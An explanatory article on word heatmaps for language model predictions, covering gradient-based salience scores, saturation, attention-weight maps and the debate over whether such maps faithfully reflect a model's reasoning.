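# Word heatmaps: showing which input words mattered to a language model's prediction

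## What a word heatmap is

A word heatmap is a text in which the colour behind each word represents a number meant to measure how much that word mattered to a language model's prediction. For example, if a model classifies the film review "Great film, but dull" as positive or negative, a typical heatmap would show "great" on dark red, "dull" on a paler blue, and "film" and "but" on white. Red means that the word pushed the model towards the label "positive", and blue towards "negative". A darker shade means a stronger push, and white means that the word made little or no difference. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) includes a heatmap in these colours. Other heatmaps use a single colour and show only the strength of the push, not its direction.

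The number that determines a word's colour is called its salience score, or attribution. The heatmap is also called a salience map or saliency map, a term that came from image recognition along with the first methods. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes one importance score per word or word piece as the most common form of highlighting, so a text of n pieces gets n scores.

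Shaded tables are far older than neural networks. *The History of the Cluster Heat Map* (Wilkinson and Friendly, 2009) describes an 1873 atlas in which Toussaint Loua hand-coloured a table of social statistics for the 20 districts of Paris, from white for low values to red for high ones. A century later, Robert Ling's program SHADE did the shading by computer, printing characters on top of one another to make a cell darker.

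### From text to probability

The salience scores describe what happens inside a trained model, so it helps to follow the review through one.

The text is first split into tokens, the units a model works on, which are words or pieces of words. In a review that Sun and colleagues reproduce, the actor's name Van Damme has become "van", "dam" and "me", and a heatmap has to score each piece separately. Each token is then replaced by an integer, its place in the model's dictionary. Tixier (2018) prepares 50,000 film reviews this way in *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP*, with index 1 for the most frequent word.

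An index carries no meaning, so the model replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Training can adjust these numbers, and related words tend to end up with similar embeddings. Tixier gives the example of a model trained on text that contains "president" but not "Obama". If the two words' embeddings are close, what the model learned about "president" carries over to "Obama". Each embedding has 60 numbers in the film-review models from *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015).

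The network then combines the words. A recurrent network, a common kind when the first word heatmaps appeared, processes the embeddings in order and updates a hidden state, which is another list of numbers. The hidden state starts at all zeros and changes with each token. After "dull", it holds whatever the network has kept of the whole review. Newer networks build hidden states for all positions in the text, one layer at a time, but they also have long lists of numbers between input and output. The steps that build and combine these lists are the model's intermediate computation.

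From the hidden states the model computes a class score, also called a logit. This is one number per label, and it can be of any size, positive or negative. With two labels a single score S is enough, and a fixed formula, the sigmoid, turns it into the probability of "positive":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 0.5 gives about 62%, and a score of 5 gives more than 99%. When there are more than two labels, a similar formula, the softmax, produces a probability for each. A model that writes text also uses the softmax, with every token in its vocabulary as a possible label.

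Sun and colleagues define their salience scores on the class score S, before this last formula turns it into a probability. This matters because the probability rises by less than half a percentage point when S goes from 5 to 6, so a word that added a full point to the score would look almost irrelevant on a map of the probability.

### The gradient

Many methods begin with the gradient, which gives, for each input number, the rate at which the class score changes when that number changes slightly. Suppose the class score is 0.50 and one of the 60 numbers in the embedding of "dull" is 0.30. If raising that number to 0.31 and changing nothing else lowers the score to 0.47, the gradient for that number is −0.03 / 0.01 = −3.

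Four words with 60 numbers each have 240 such rates, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. A heatmap needs one number per word, so each word's 60 rates have to be combined into one. There are several ways to do this, and they produce different heatmaps. Tixier explains the result as a ranking in which the top words are those that need to change the least to change the class score the most. This ranking measures how sensitive the score is to each word, which is different from how much the word contributed to the score. The simplest kind of text classifier shows the difference.

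### When the map is the whole explanation

That classifier counts words. It multiplies each count by a weight that it learned in training and adds up the results. With invented weights, the review from the beginning comes out like this:

| Word | Count | Weight | Contribution | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1 | +2 | +2 | dark red |
| film | 1 | 0 | 0 | white |
| but | 1 | 0 | 0 | white |
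| dull | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | blue |
| Total | | | +0.5 | |

The total of +0.5 is the class score, which gives a probability of about 62% for "positive". For this model, the heatmap shows the whole calculation. Anyone with the table can redo it and work out what the model would predict for a different review: without "dull" the score is +2 and the probability 88%, and without "great" they are −1.5 and 18%. "Dull" lowers the score by 1.5 in every review where it occurs once, whatever the other words are.

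One more "great" always adds 2 points, so the gradient for the count of "great" is +2. The gradient is +2 even for a review that does not contain the word, although the word's contribution to that review is zero.

People who knew such models had good reason to find word heatmaps natural. Li and colleagues open their paper by contrasting older classifiers, which put weights on features a person can understand, with networks that run on embeddings. But not all the older systems were as transparent as the four-word table. In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) write that one could inspect the weights "in theory", but question how feasible this was for some of the larger statistical models.

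Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, write that applying this picture to other models requires assuming that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. They call this the linearity assumption. They note that it is used in the literature, but they do not necessarily endorse it.

### "Not bad"

The assumption that words contribute independently fails when a text contains "not". If "good" has a weight of +1 and "bad" has a weight of −1, "not" would need a weight below −1 to make "not good" negative and above +1 to make "not bad" positive, which is impossible. Builders of older systems could solve this by giving the pair "not bad" its own weight. Tixier explains that a neural network receives only the single words and has to combine them itself.

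Suppose a network gives "bad" a score of −1, "not" a score of 0 and "not bad" a score of +1. One way to measure how much each word contributes to that +1 is to remove it. Removing "not" lowers the score by 2, and removing "bad" lowers it by 1. These effects add up to 3, three times the score they should explain. Other rules divide the score so that the shares do add up, and some of them are sensible, but the method's designer has to choose the rule because the network only computes a score for the pair.

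Li and colleagues call the class score of a deep network "a highly non-linear function" and approximate it with a linear one whose weights come from the gradient. Those weights hold only near one text. The word "dull" always has the weight −1.5 in the word-count model, but in a network its weight can differ from review to review, so a map of one review is a poor guide to the next.

Sometimes a prediction depends on something larger than a single word. Sun and colleagues give the example "the movie is fascinating", where "fascinating" matters most to the prediction. If "not" is added before it, the most important part becomes the phrase "not fascinating". In another of their examples, a fact-checking model compares a claim with a piece of evidence, and the name "Rodney" occurs in both. A word heatmap can colour both occurrences, but it can't show that the match between them supported the verdict.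 Showing that requires a score for each pair of tokens. For a text of 100 tokens, that means a table of 10,000 numbers, which can't be shown by colouring the words.

### Two pictures that look similar

Belinkov and Glass discuss salience maps together with two other kinds of picture, and it is easy to take one for another.

A grid of attention weights has one cell for each pair of positions. An attention weight is the share a model gives to information from one position when it computes another. Belinkov and Glass reprint a grid from a translation system, with English words as columns, French words as rows, and shades of grey showing the weights. The model uses these weights in its computation, but researchers disagree about whether a large weight means a large influence on the output.

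The remaining kind of picture colours each word by the activity of one hidden unit, a single number in the hidden state that changes from token to token. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found units whose activity tracks quotes, brackets and the length of a line. Such a picture can look exactly like a salience map, so a reader needs the caption to tell them apart. Belinkov and Glass show a unit that follows the position of words in the sentence, with red for values above zero and blue for values below, and Sun and colleagues use the same two colours for words that count for and against a label. A unit's activity is not tied to any particular prediction, so a word can be bright red even if it had no effect on the label.

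Of the three, only the salience map gives each word a number for its importance to one prediction.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg describe heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input were more relevant to a model's decision. Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model actually relied on, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility without regard to whether the explanation is faithful or the model is correct.

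The two are hard to keep apart in practice, because people are good at making sense of coloured text. *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016) contains heatmaps for a network that judges how polite a request is. On one of them, "please" and "could you" have some colour, as expected, but "help" has much more. The paper's explanation is that requests on Wikipedia come down to asking for help, which presumably reduces the social distance. That may well be right, but the explanation came after the map, and nobody would have needed one if "please" had been the darkest word.

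In their survey, Sun and colleagues colour one negative film review by three methods, and the three maps differ a good deal. They prefer the map that marks "bad", "sucks" and "hate", and say that it marks these words correctly. Readers do associate these words with a negative review. But "bad" appears in the phrase "not that bad", which is faint praise, and the comparison includes no check of what the model did with the word. Their preference is therefore based on how plausible the map looks. They add that the same method will not always be the best, and advise using several.

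Testing whether a heatmap helps its readers does not show whether it reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and distrust the others, so they make better decisions, even though the highlighting is designed to have no basis in the model's reasoning.

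Some users may only need an explanation to be useful. That is not enough for a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation as the model's actual reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. They also think tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether a heatmap was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the heatmap.

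They want faithfulness judged by degree. An explanation approximates the model and by definition loses information, so they do not expect any method to pass a strict yes-or-no test. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. How to measure the degree is still unsettled. Six years later, Sun calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can change with the task and the model.

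## The first maps from derivatives, 2013 to 2016

The earliest word heatmaps used a method from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman set out to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on a class score. Their network had learned to sort pictures into 1,000 classes from 1.2 million labelled examples.

Simonyan and colleagues began with a model that adds up weighted pixel values, as the word-count classifier adds up weighted words. Pixels are easy to rank in such a model because the size of a pixel's weight shows how important it is. For a deep network, they replaced the weights with the gradient of the class score at one particular picture, which takes a single backward pass to compute. A colour pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the gradient has three values for each pixel, and they took the largest,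 ignoring plus and minus signs, as the measure of the pixel's importance. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique to Bayesian classification in 2010.

They expected the highest-scoring pixels to lie on the object that the network had recognised, and they entered a competition for locating objects in pictures. Because the map alone might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they took the highest-scoring 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and the lowest-scoring 30% as a sample of the background, then used a program to separate the two by colour. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object locations. Their own network had only seen labels such as the name of the object, yet its maps clearly contained information about where things were.

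Locating the object is a different task from finding the pixels the network used. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that an object's surroundings can also contribute to a prediction. In their example of a butterfly on a leaf, some of the leaf's pixels also received high scores. A map that correctly highlighted those pixels would lose points in a competition for locating objects.

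### Turning a word down

A pixel's brightness can change slightly, but words are numbered entries in the model's vocabulary, with nothing between entries 17 and 18. Computing a gradient for a word therefore requires defining what a small change to a word would be.

*Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, 2014) applied the image method to film reviews. Later that year, *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) wrote out the calculation for a single word. It represents the word as a list of numbers, one for each entry in the dictionary, with a 1 for the word in the text and a 0 for every other word. Lowering the 1 to 0.99 makes every number in the word's embedding 1% smaller, which provides the small change needed to calculate a derivative.

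The rate of change for the switch follows from the gradient for the embedding. If the embedding consists of the numbers e₁, e₂ and so on, and g₁, g₂ and so on are their gradients, the rate is

g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …

This sum is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, and researchers now usually call the method gradient times input. Denil and colleagues used the absolute value of the dot product as a word's salience score.

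The sum can also be read as an estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe in *Not Just A Black Box*. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the input goes to zero. This is true in a classifier that counts words, so there gradient times input, unlike the gradient alone, is exactly the word's contribution. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for linear models, gradient times input is the only method that meets three common requirements for dividing a score among its inputs.

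Denil and colleagues took the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the class score. The loss is the quantity that training reduces. For a classifier that ends in a softmax, it is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. They ran a review through the network and used the opposite of its prediction as the "correct" label, because this makes the loss as large as possible.

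The label is inverted to make the gradients larger. Suppose the network gives "positive" a probability of 99%. With "positive" as the correct label, a small rise in the class score changes the loss by only 0.01 times that rise. With "negative" as the correct label, the loss changes by 0.99 times the rise, so every gradient is 99 times larger. With only two labels, this factor is the same for every word, so the words in a review keep the same order.

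### The test on film reviews

Denil and colleagues used a network that combines the words of each sentence into a sentence embedding, then combines the sentence embeddings into an embedding for the whole review. They could therefore stop the backward pass at the sentence embeddings and compute one score per sentence in the same way. Their pictures show each review in black, with the highest-scoring fifth of its sentences in colour.

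To find out whether these were good sentences to pick, they trained a second classifier, a simple statistical model called Naive Bayes, on full reviews from the film site IMDB. They then gave it only the extracted sentences of reviews it had not seen. If the extraction had kept the right sentences, Naive Bayes should still be able to tell positive reviews from negative ones. On full reviews it was right 83.04% of the time. On shortened reviews its accuracy depended on how the sentences had been picked:

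| Share of sentences kept | Gradient scores from the main network | Gradient scores from a simpler network | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.74% | 81.98% | 79.79% |
| 33% | 82.72% | 80.39% | 76.72% |
| 25% | 82.94% | 80.18% | 74.87% |
| 20% | 82.84% | 79.70% | 73.20% |

Keeping only the chosen fifth of the sentences lowered accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points, while keeping a random fifth lowered it by almost ten. Using the first and last sentence of each review, a common rule of thumb, gave an accuracy of just 68.62%. Denil and colleagues explain that many reviews open with a plot summary or an account of where the reviewer saw the film. The earlier paper from the same year reports nearly the same results, with 83.03% accuracy on full reviews and 82.67% on the chosen fifth.

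These figures are good evidence that the method finds sentences that express an opinion, but weaker evidence about the network. Naive Bayes is a different model, and its accuracy depends on whether the sentences reveal the label, not on how the network used them. A person who marked the most opinionated sentences might do just as well without seeing the network. The test also covers only sentences, so it doesn't show whether the scores for single words are any good.

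### A grid for every sentence

Li and colleagues posted their paper in 2015 and presented it at a conference in San Diego in June 2016. They also started from the image method, but they left out the multiplication by the embedding. For each number e in a word's embedding, the salience score is the absolute value of its gradient:

S(e) = |w(e)|, where w(e) is the derivative of the class score with respect to e

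The class here is the correct label, which need not be the one that the model predicted.

Li and colleagues showed these values in grids, with a row for each word and a column for each of the 60 numbers in its embedding, rather than combining them into one score per word. "I hate the movie" has four rows of 60 cells, and a reader judges a word's importance by how much of its row stands out.

They drew these grids for three models they had trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences with sentiment labels for each sentence and for the phrases inside it. The first was a simple recurrent network. The second was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add. The third was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence forwards and backwards. With two labels,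 positive and negative, the three models classified 85.0%, 87.0% and 87.8% of sentences correctly. With five labels, from very negative to very positive, they classified 42.9%, 46.9% and 48.8% correctly.

For "I hate the movie", the row for "hate" stands out in all three grids. The focus is sharper for the LSTM than for the simple network, and sharpest for the bidirectional LSTM, where the other words have almost no colour. When Li and colleagues added "that I saw last night" to the end of the sentence, "hate" still stood out, but in the simple network's grid, words unrelated to sentiment also had a lot of colour. They concluded that the gates make LSTMs better at filtering out irrelevant information. That would fit the accuracy figures, but the conclusion assumes that the grids show what each model used.

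The paper also describes these grids inconsistently. Its formula uses the derivative of the class score, but its description of the figures refers to the derivative of the loss. With two labels this would hardly matter, since the two derivatives differ by a factor that is the same for every word, as in the 99% example. With five labels, the gradient of the loss mixes the gradients of all five class scores in proportions that depend on each label's probability. A word that mainly affects the score for "neutral" could then have a strong colour on a map meant to explain "very negative".

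Others soon drew grids of the same kind. *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* includes grids for requests. In one request, "why would you" had the most weight. In another, "thanks for" had the most weight, rather than the greeting "hey".

### Maps for copied text and maps without a gradient

The same paper contains another kind of grid, for a sequence-to-sequence model. Such a model encodes a text into a hidden state and then generates a new text from it, one token at a time. Li and colleagues trained theirs as an autoencoder, to reproduce the sentence it had just encoded. They used 4 million English sentences averaging 22.5 words.

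Each word the model writes is a separate prediction, so it needs its own set of scores. The grid shows how strongly each earlier word affects each predicted word, and each cell is an average over the 1,000 numbers in a word's embedding. When the model is about to write "hate", the input words around "hate" have high scores, and the same happens with "movie" and "plot". Towards the end of the sentence, influence shifts from the input words to the words already written. For "boring", the output words "plot" and "is" score higher than "boring" in the input.

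Li and colleagues interpret this as the growing influence of the language model, meaning that the network increasingly predicts each word from the words before it. But many words could follow "plot is", so if the network reproduced "boring" correctly, it must have kept some information about that word from the input. The low score may not reflect that information. The paper does not test which explanation is correct.

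Li and colleagues also tried a map that needs no gradient. It averages the embeddings of all words in a sentence, then scores each number in a word's embedding by its squared difference from the average. They reasoned that training makes words that indicate the label different from the rest, so that those words can still stand out after many layers of computation. They thought the map emphasised sentiment words well, but said it only works if the model learned its embeddings from scratch during training.

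It has a more basic limitation as an explanation of a prediction, which is that it uses only the embeddings and none of the model's later computation. Reordering the words of a sentence therefore doesn't change their scores. Each word would score the same in "The plot is good, the acting is not" as in "The plot is not good, the acting is". The scores also don't depend on the label, so the map cannot show whether a word counted for or against that label.

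### From many numbers to one

Most later heatmaps give each word a single colour, and the way they combine the values in a row of the grid can change the picture completely. Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, and two words in a review have these values:

| | "great" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.3, −0.5, 0.1 |
| Gradient | 1, 1, −1 | −3, 2, 1 |
| Largest absolute gradient | 1 | 3 |
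| Average absolute gradient | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of the gradients | +1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | +1.6 | −1.8 |

The largest absolute gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues used for pixels, makes "dull" three times as important as "great". The plain sum gives "dull" zero importance because its positive and negative gradients cancel. Gradient times input gives the two words almost equal strength and opposite signs, so it is the only row that offers a sensible basis for colouring one word red and the other blue. Absolute values cannot show direction, and the sign of a plain gradient only shows how the model's output would change if a number in the embedding increased, which has no obvious meaning for a word.

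Adding up an input's gradients can cancel them out even when the input matters. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of several small LSTMs by hand, so it was known exactly how they worked. One of them decides whether a string contains more a's than b's by adding a fixed amount for every "a" and subtracting the same amount for every "b", so every letter matters equally. The plain gradient gave every letter a score of zero, because each letter's two gradients were equal and opposite, and the method added them. Gradient times input gave the a's positive scores and the b's negative ones, as it should.

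Shrikumar and colleagues found that multiplying by the input also made maps of pictures look much clearer. But the multiplication makes the score depend on what an input of zero means. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, note that gradient times input implicitly compares the input with an input of all zeros. In a picture of a white digit on black, zero is the background, but an embedding of all zeros does not represent any particular word, and a model may not treat it as neutral.

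### "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting"

The most instructive map in Li and colleagues' paper is the simple recurrent network's grid for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", a sentence whose correct label is negative. The grid highlights the wrong clause. Only the second clause stands out, and "I hate the movie" has almost no colour.

The network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, but someone who saw only this grid would probably conclude that it had forgotten the beginning of the sentence by the time it reached the end. That conclusion would seem plausible because simple recurrent networks are known for this weakness.

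Li and colleagues then gave the network only the clause "though the plot is interesting", and it predicted "positive" with high confidence. The negative prediction for the full sentence must therefore have come from "I hate the movie", which the grid left blank, and that clause must have outweighed the words with the strongest colours.

The other two models' grids for the same sentence look more sensible, but Li and colleagues do not report the same check for them. The LSTM's grid emphasises the first clause and has little colour on the second, while the bidirectional LSTM's grid emphasises both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting".

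This example covers only one sentence and one model, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen, but it does show that they can happen with an ordinary sentence and an ordinary trained network. Discovering the failure took an additional experiment, because nothing about the grid itself looked wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation when the class score is highly nonlinear. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) calls it an "overly strong assumption" that the score is a linear combination of the inputs.

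### Why a slope can miss a word

A gradient describes how the score responds to a slight change in an input. A word can have a large effect on the score even though changing it slightly would do almost nothing. This happens when the word has already pushed some part of the network to its limit, which is called saturation.

The simple recurrent network in Li and colleagues' experiment uses a function called tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. It is steep around zero and almost flat further out: tanh(0) is 0 and tanh(3) is 0.995, but going from 3 to 3.1 adds less than 0.001. Suppose a very small model computes its class score from two words as

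S = −4 × tanh(3 × hate) + interesting

where each word has the value 1 if it is in the review and 0 if it is not. For a review with both words the score is −3.98 + 1 = −2.98, which gives a probability of about 5% for "positive". Removing one word at a time shows which of them matters more:

| | Effect of removing the word on S | Probability of "positive" without it | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hate" | +3.98 | 73% | −0.12 |
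| "interesting" | −1.00 | 2% | +1.00 |

The prediction is negative because of "hate", but the gradient for "interesting" is more than eight times as large. A heatmap would therefore colour "interesting" strongly and "hate" very faintly. The grid for the simple recurrent network shows the same pattern. Multiplying each gradient by its input changes nothing here, because both inputs are 1.

The gradient for "hate" correctly shows that weakening the word slightly from full strength would barely change the score. Near zero strength, the slope is −12, about three times the word's actual effect. Averaging the slope over all strengths from 0 to 1 gives the actual effect, −3.98. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in response to saturation, is based on this idea.

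In a recurrent network the problem can get worse with every word. Take a hidden state with a single number, which the network updates at each word by the rule

new state = tanh(3 × old state + input)

Suppose that in "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", "hate" provides an input of −3 and every other word provides 0. The state starts at 0, jumps to −0.995 at "hate", and is still −0.995 seven words later, at the end of the sentence. But each of those seven steps multiplies the gradient by about 0.03, so less than a billionth of it is left by the time it gets back to "hate". A gradient can therefore vanish on its way back to an early word even when the network retains that word. Li and colleagues did not look for saturated units, so it is unknown whether this happened in their network.

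Functions other than tanh cause the same problem. Many networks use the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the output is 1 entirely because of x, but the gradient is 0. Gradient times input is therefore 2 × 0 = 0, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

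Saturation can also occur when two words provide the same evidence. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays the same. If both inputs are 1, the gradient for each is zero, and setting only one of them to zero also leaves the output unchanged. The same could happen with a review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful" if either word alone is enough for the network to classify the review as positive.

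A slope can also make an input look far too important. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs zero until its input reaches 10, then outputs the amount by which the input exceeds 10. At an input of 9.99, the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives a score of zero. At 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the slope is 1, so the score is 10.01.

Computing the gradient from the class score avoids saturation in the final softmax or sigmoid, but not deeper in the network. Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that LSTM gates have almost no gradient when fully open or fully closed, even though these settings can be very significant.

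Gradient-based maps can fail completely, as they did on one of Hao's hand-built LSTMs. The network reads a string of round and square brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. The answer depends on the last bracket still open, and the network's prediction is always correct. But the network is so strongly saturated that the plain gradient, gradient times input and even integrated gradients gave every bracket a score of zero.

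For another task, finding certain pairs of letters in a string, Hao made the same network more and more saturated without changing any of its answers. The gradient times input maps for a sample string changed and eventually went entirely blank. Hao also removed the highest-scoring letters one by one until no such pair was left. On average, the best possible order would have removed 42.7% of the string, compared with 65.7% for gradient times input, 96.1% for random removal and 97.8% for the plain gradient, which was therefore no better than chance. Neither method worked on a second network that solved the same task in a different way, where both had to remove 96.0%.

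Hao chose extreme weights for these networks, and trained networks may be less saturated, so the examples don't show how often saturation spoils a heatmap in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists saturation as a weakness of any purely local method, including the plain gradient and gradient times input. It adds that in deep networks the gradient can also change rapidly between nearly identical inputs, and that this gets worse with depth. One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients from many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

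## Attention weights drawn as heatmaps, 2014 to 2020

Machine translation produced another kind of heatmap around the same time as the first gradient maps. It needed no backward pass because the system had already computed the attention weights as part of translating.

Earlier neural translation systems, like Li and colleagues' autoencoder, represented the whole source sentence with a single hidden state. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that one state couldn't hold enough information about a long sentence. Their system keeps a hidden state for every source word and makes a new combination of these states for each word it generates. On an English-to-French test, it scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 17.82 for a system with a single hidden state.

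### From scores to a grid

Before each French word, a small network compares the translating part's current state with the hidden state of each English word. It gives each English word a compatibility score, which measures how well that position fits the French word about to come. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are all positive and add up to 1. Finally, the system multiplies each hidden state h by its weight α and adds up the results:

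c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …

If three English words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, so c consists mostly of the first word's hidden state. The system predicts the next French word from c, its own current state and the previous French word. Training adjusts the compatibility network along with the rest of the system, without labels showing which English word corresponds to which French word.

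Each French word has one row of weights, and the rows for a whole translation make up the grid that Belinkov and Glass reprint. Black stands for a weight of 0 and white for 1. The brightest cells mostly run down the diagonal, because English and French word order is largely the same. But the order reverses when "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne". In the row for "zone", the bright cell is under "Area", two words past the diagonal. In the rows for "économique" and "européenne", the bright cells are under "Economic" and "European".

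In another grid, "the man" is translated as "l'homme", and the row for "l'" has weight on both English words. This makes sense because "the" can be "le", "la", "les" or "l'" in French, depending on the word that follows.

### One row for a classifier

Attention heatmaps soon spread to other tasks. Belinkov and Glass list examples from summarisation, word inflection and matching users on social media. A classifier makes only one prediction per text, so its grid is a single row with one positive number per word. Colouring the words by these numbers gives a picture that looks just like a salience map, with no extra computation.

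Bahdanau and colleagues described an attention weight as reflecting the importance of a hidden state for generating the next word. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models". In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found many claims of this kind but no formal test of them, and noted that one of the two had made such a claim himself.

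### "Waste" or "was"

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations, mainly on bidirectional LSTMs with an attention layer on top. The tasks included classifying film reviews and hospital discharge summaries, and answering questions about news articles.

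To measure agreement, they used Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of words in a text and subtracts the share of pairs that two measures rank in opposite orders from the share they rank in the same order. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. They compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when a word is removed. For contrast, they also trained a simpler network that computes each hidden state from one word alone. These are some of the average values:

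| Texts | LSTM: attention and gradient | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Simpler network: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball posts (or hockey) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Summaries of diabetes patients | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Low agreement with gradients doesn't prove that the attention weights are wrong, because gradients can be badly wrong themselves, as they were in the map of "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as the truth either. But in the LSTMs, gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

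Long texts may also lower tau because they contain many irrelevant words, which are ranked in arbitrary order. Jain and Wallace answer that this should have lowered the other correlations too, but they concede that attention and the other measures might still agree on the few most important words.

To test the second expectation, they kept a trained network's hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text, and in many texts the prediction barely changed, even when a single word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping a classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value.

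In one negative review, the original weights highlight "waste", from "what a waste of time". The search found weights that highlight "was" instead and produce the same output, 0.01. Shuffling this review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Someone who saw only one of the two maps would attribute the verdict to whichever word it highlighted.

For many texts, the search found weights almost as different from the originals as possible. Summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. Jain and Wallace think a few words in these summaries are strong evidence of the diagnosis, so moving weight away from them changes the prediction. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) repeated both kinds of test on medical records and again found that LSTM attention weights agreed only modestly with gradients. In a large majority of cases, the alternative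 weights left the prediction unchanged.

### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that a large weight marks a hidden state that matters to the rest of the calculation. They did not test whether weights match words. They set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the others so the total was again 1, and recorded whether the predicted label changed. Their models sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten possible labels.

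Some of these models have a final layer of attention over whole sentences, and a document often has ten or fewer. In the vast majority of documents, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the output more than removing a random one, as expected if weights indicate importance. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted label. This may be partly because sentences repeat the same information. If several sentences of a question are about sport, any one of them may be enough to classify it.

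Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight until the label changed. If the order reflects importance, this should take few removals. The attention order often took fewer removals than a random order, but usually more than an order based on gradients. In each of the 16 models whose hidden states combine several words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models with attention over single words, changing the label often required removing a large share of the text.

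The gradient had an advantage in this test because Serrano and Smith computed it for the attention weights themselves. It therefore estimates the effect of changing a weight, which is close to what the test does by removing weights. Still, removing a smaller set of weights could change the model's decision, and picking the largest weights did not find that set. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention weights predict importance, but only noisily.

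### "Attention is not not Explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace detached the weights and set them freely for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so a search can adjust 179 weights while preserving only one output, and unsurprisingly it succeeds. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without it being the only one.

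"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all, by training LSTMs that gave every word the same attention weight. This made almost no difference to performance on two news datasets, so the paper excluded them from its later tests of whether attention explains predictions.

Their next experiment used a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours, combined with weights from elsewhere. If an LSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should be of no use to this network. Performance is given as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms:

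| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
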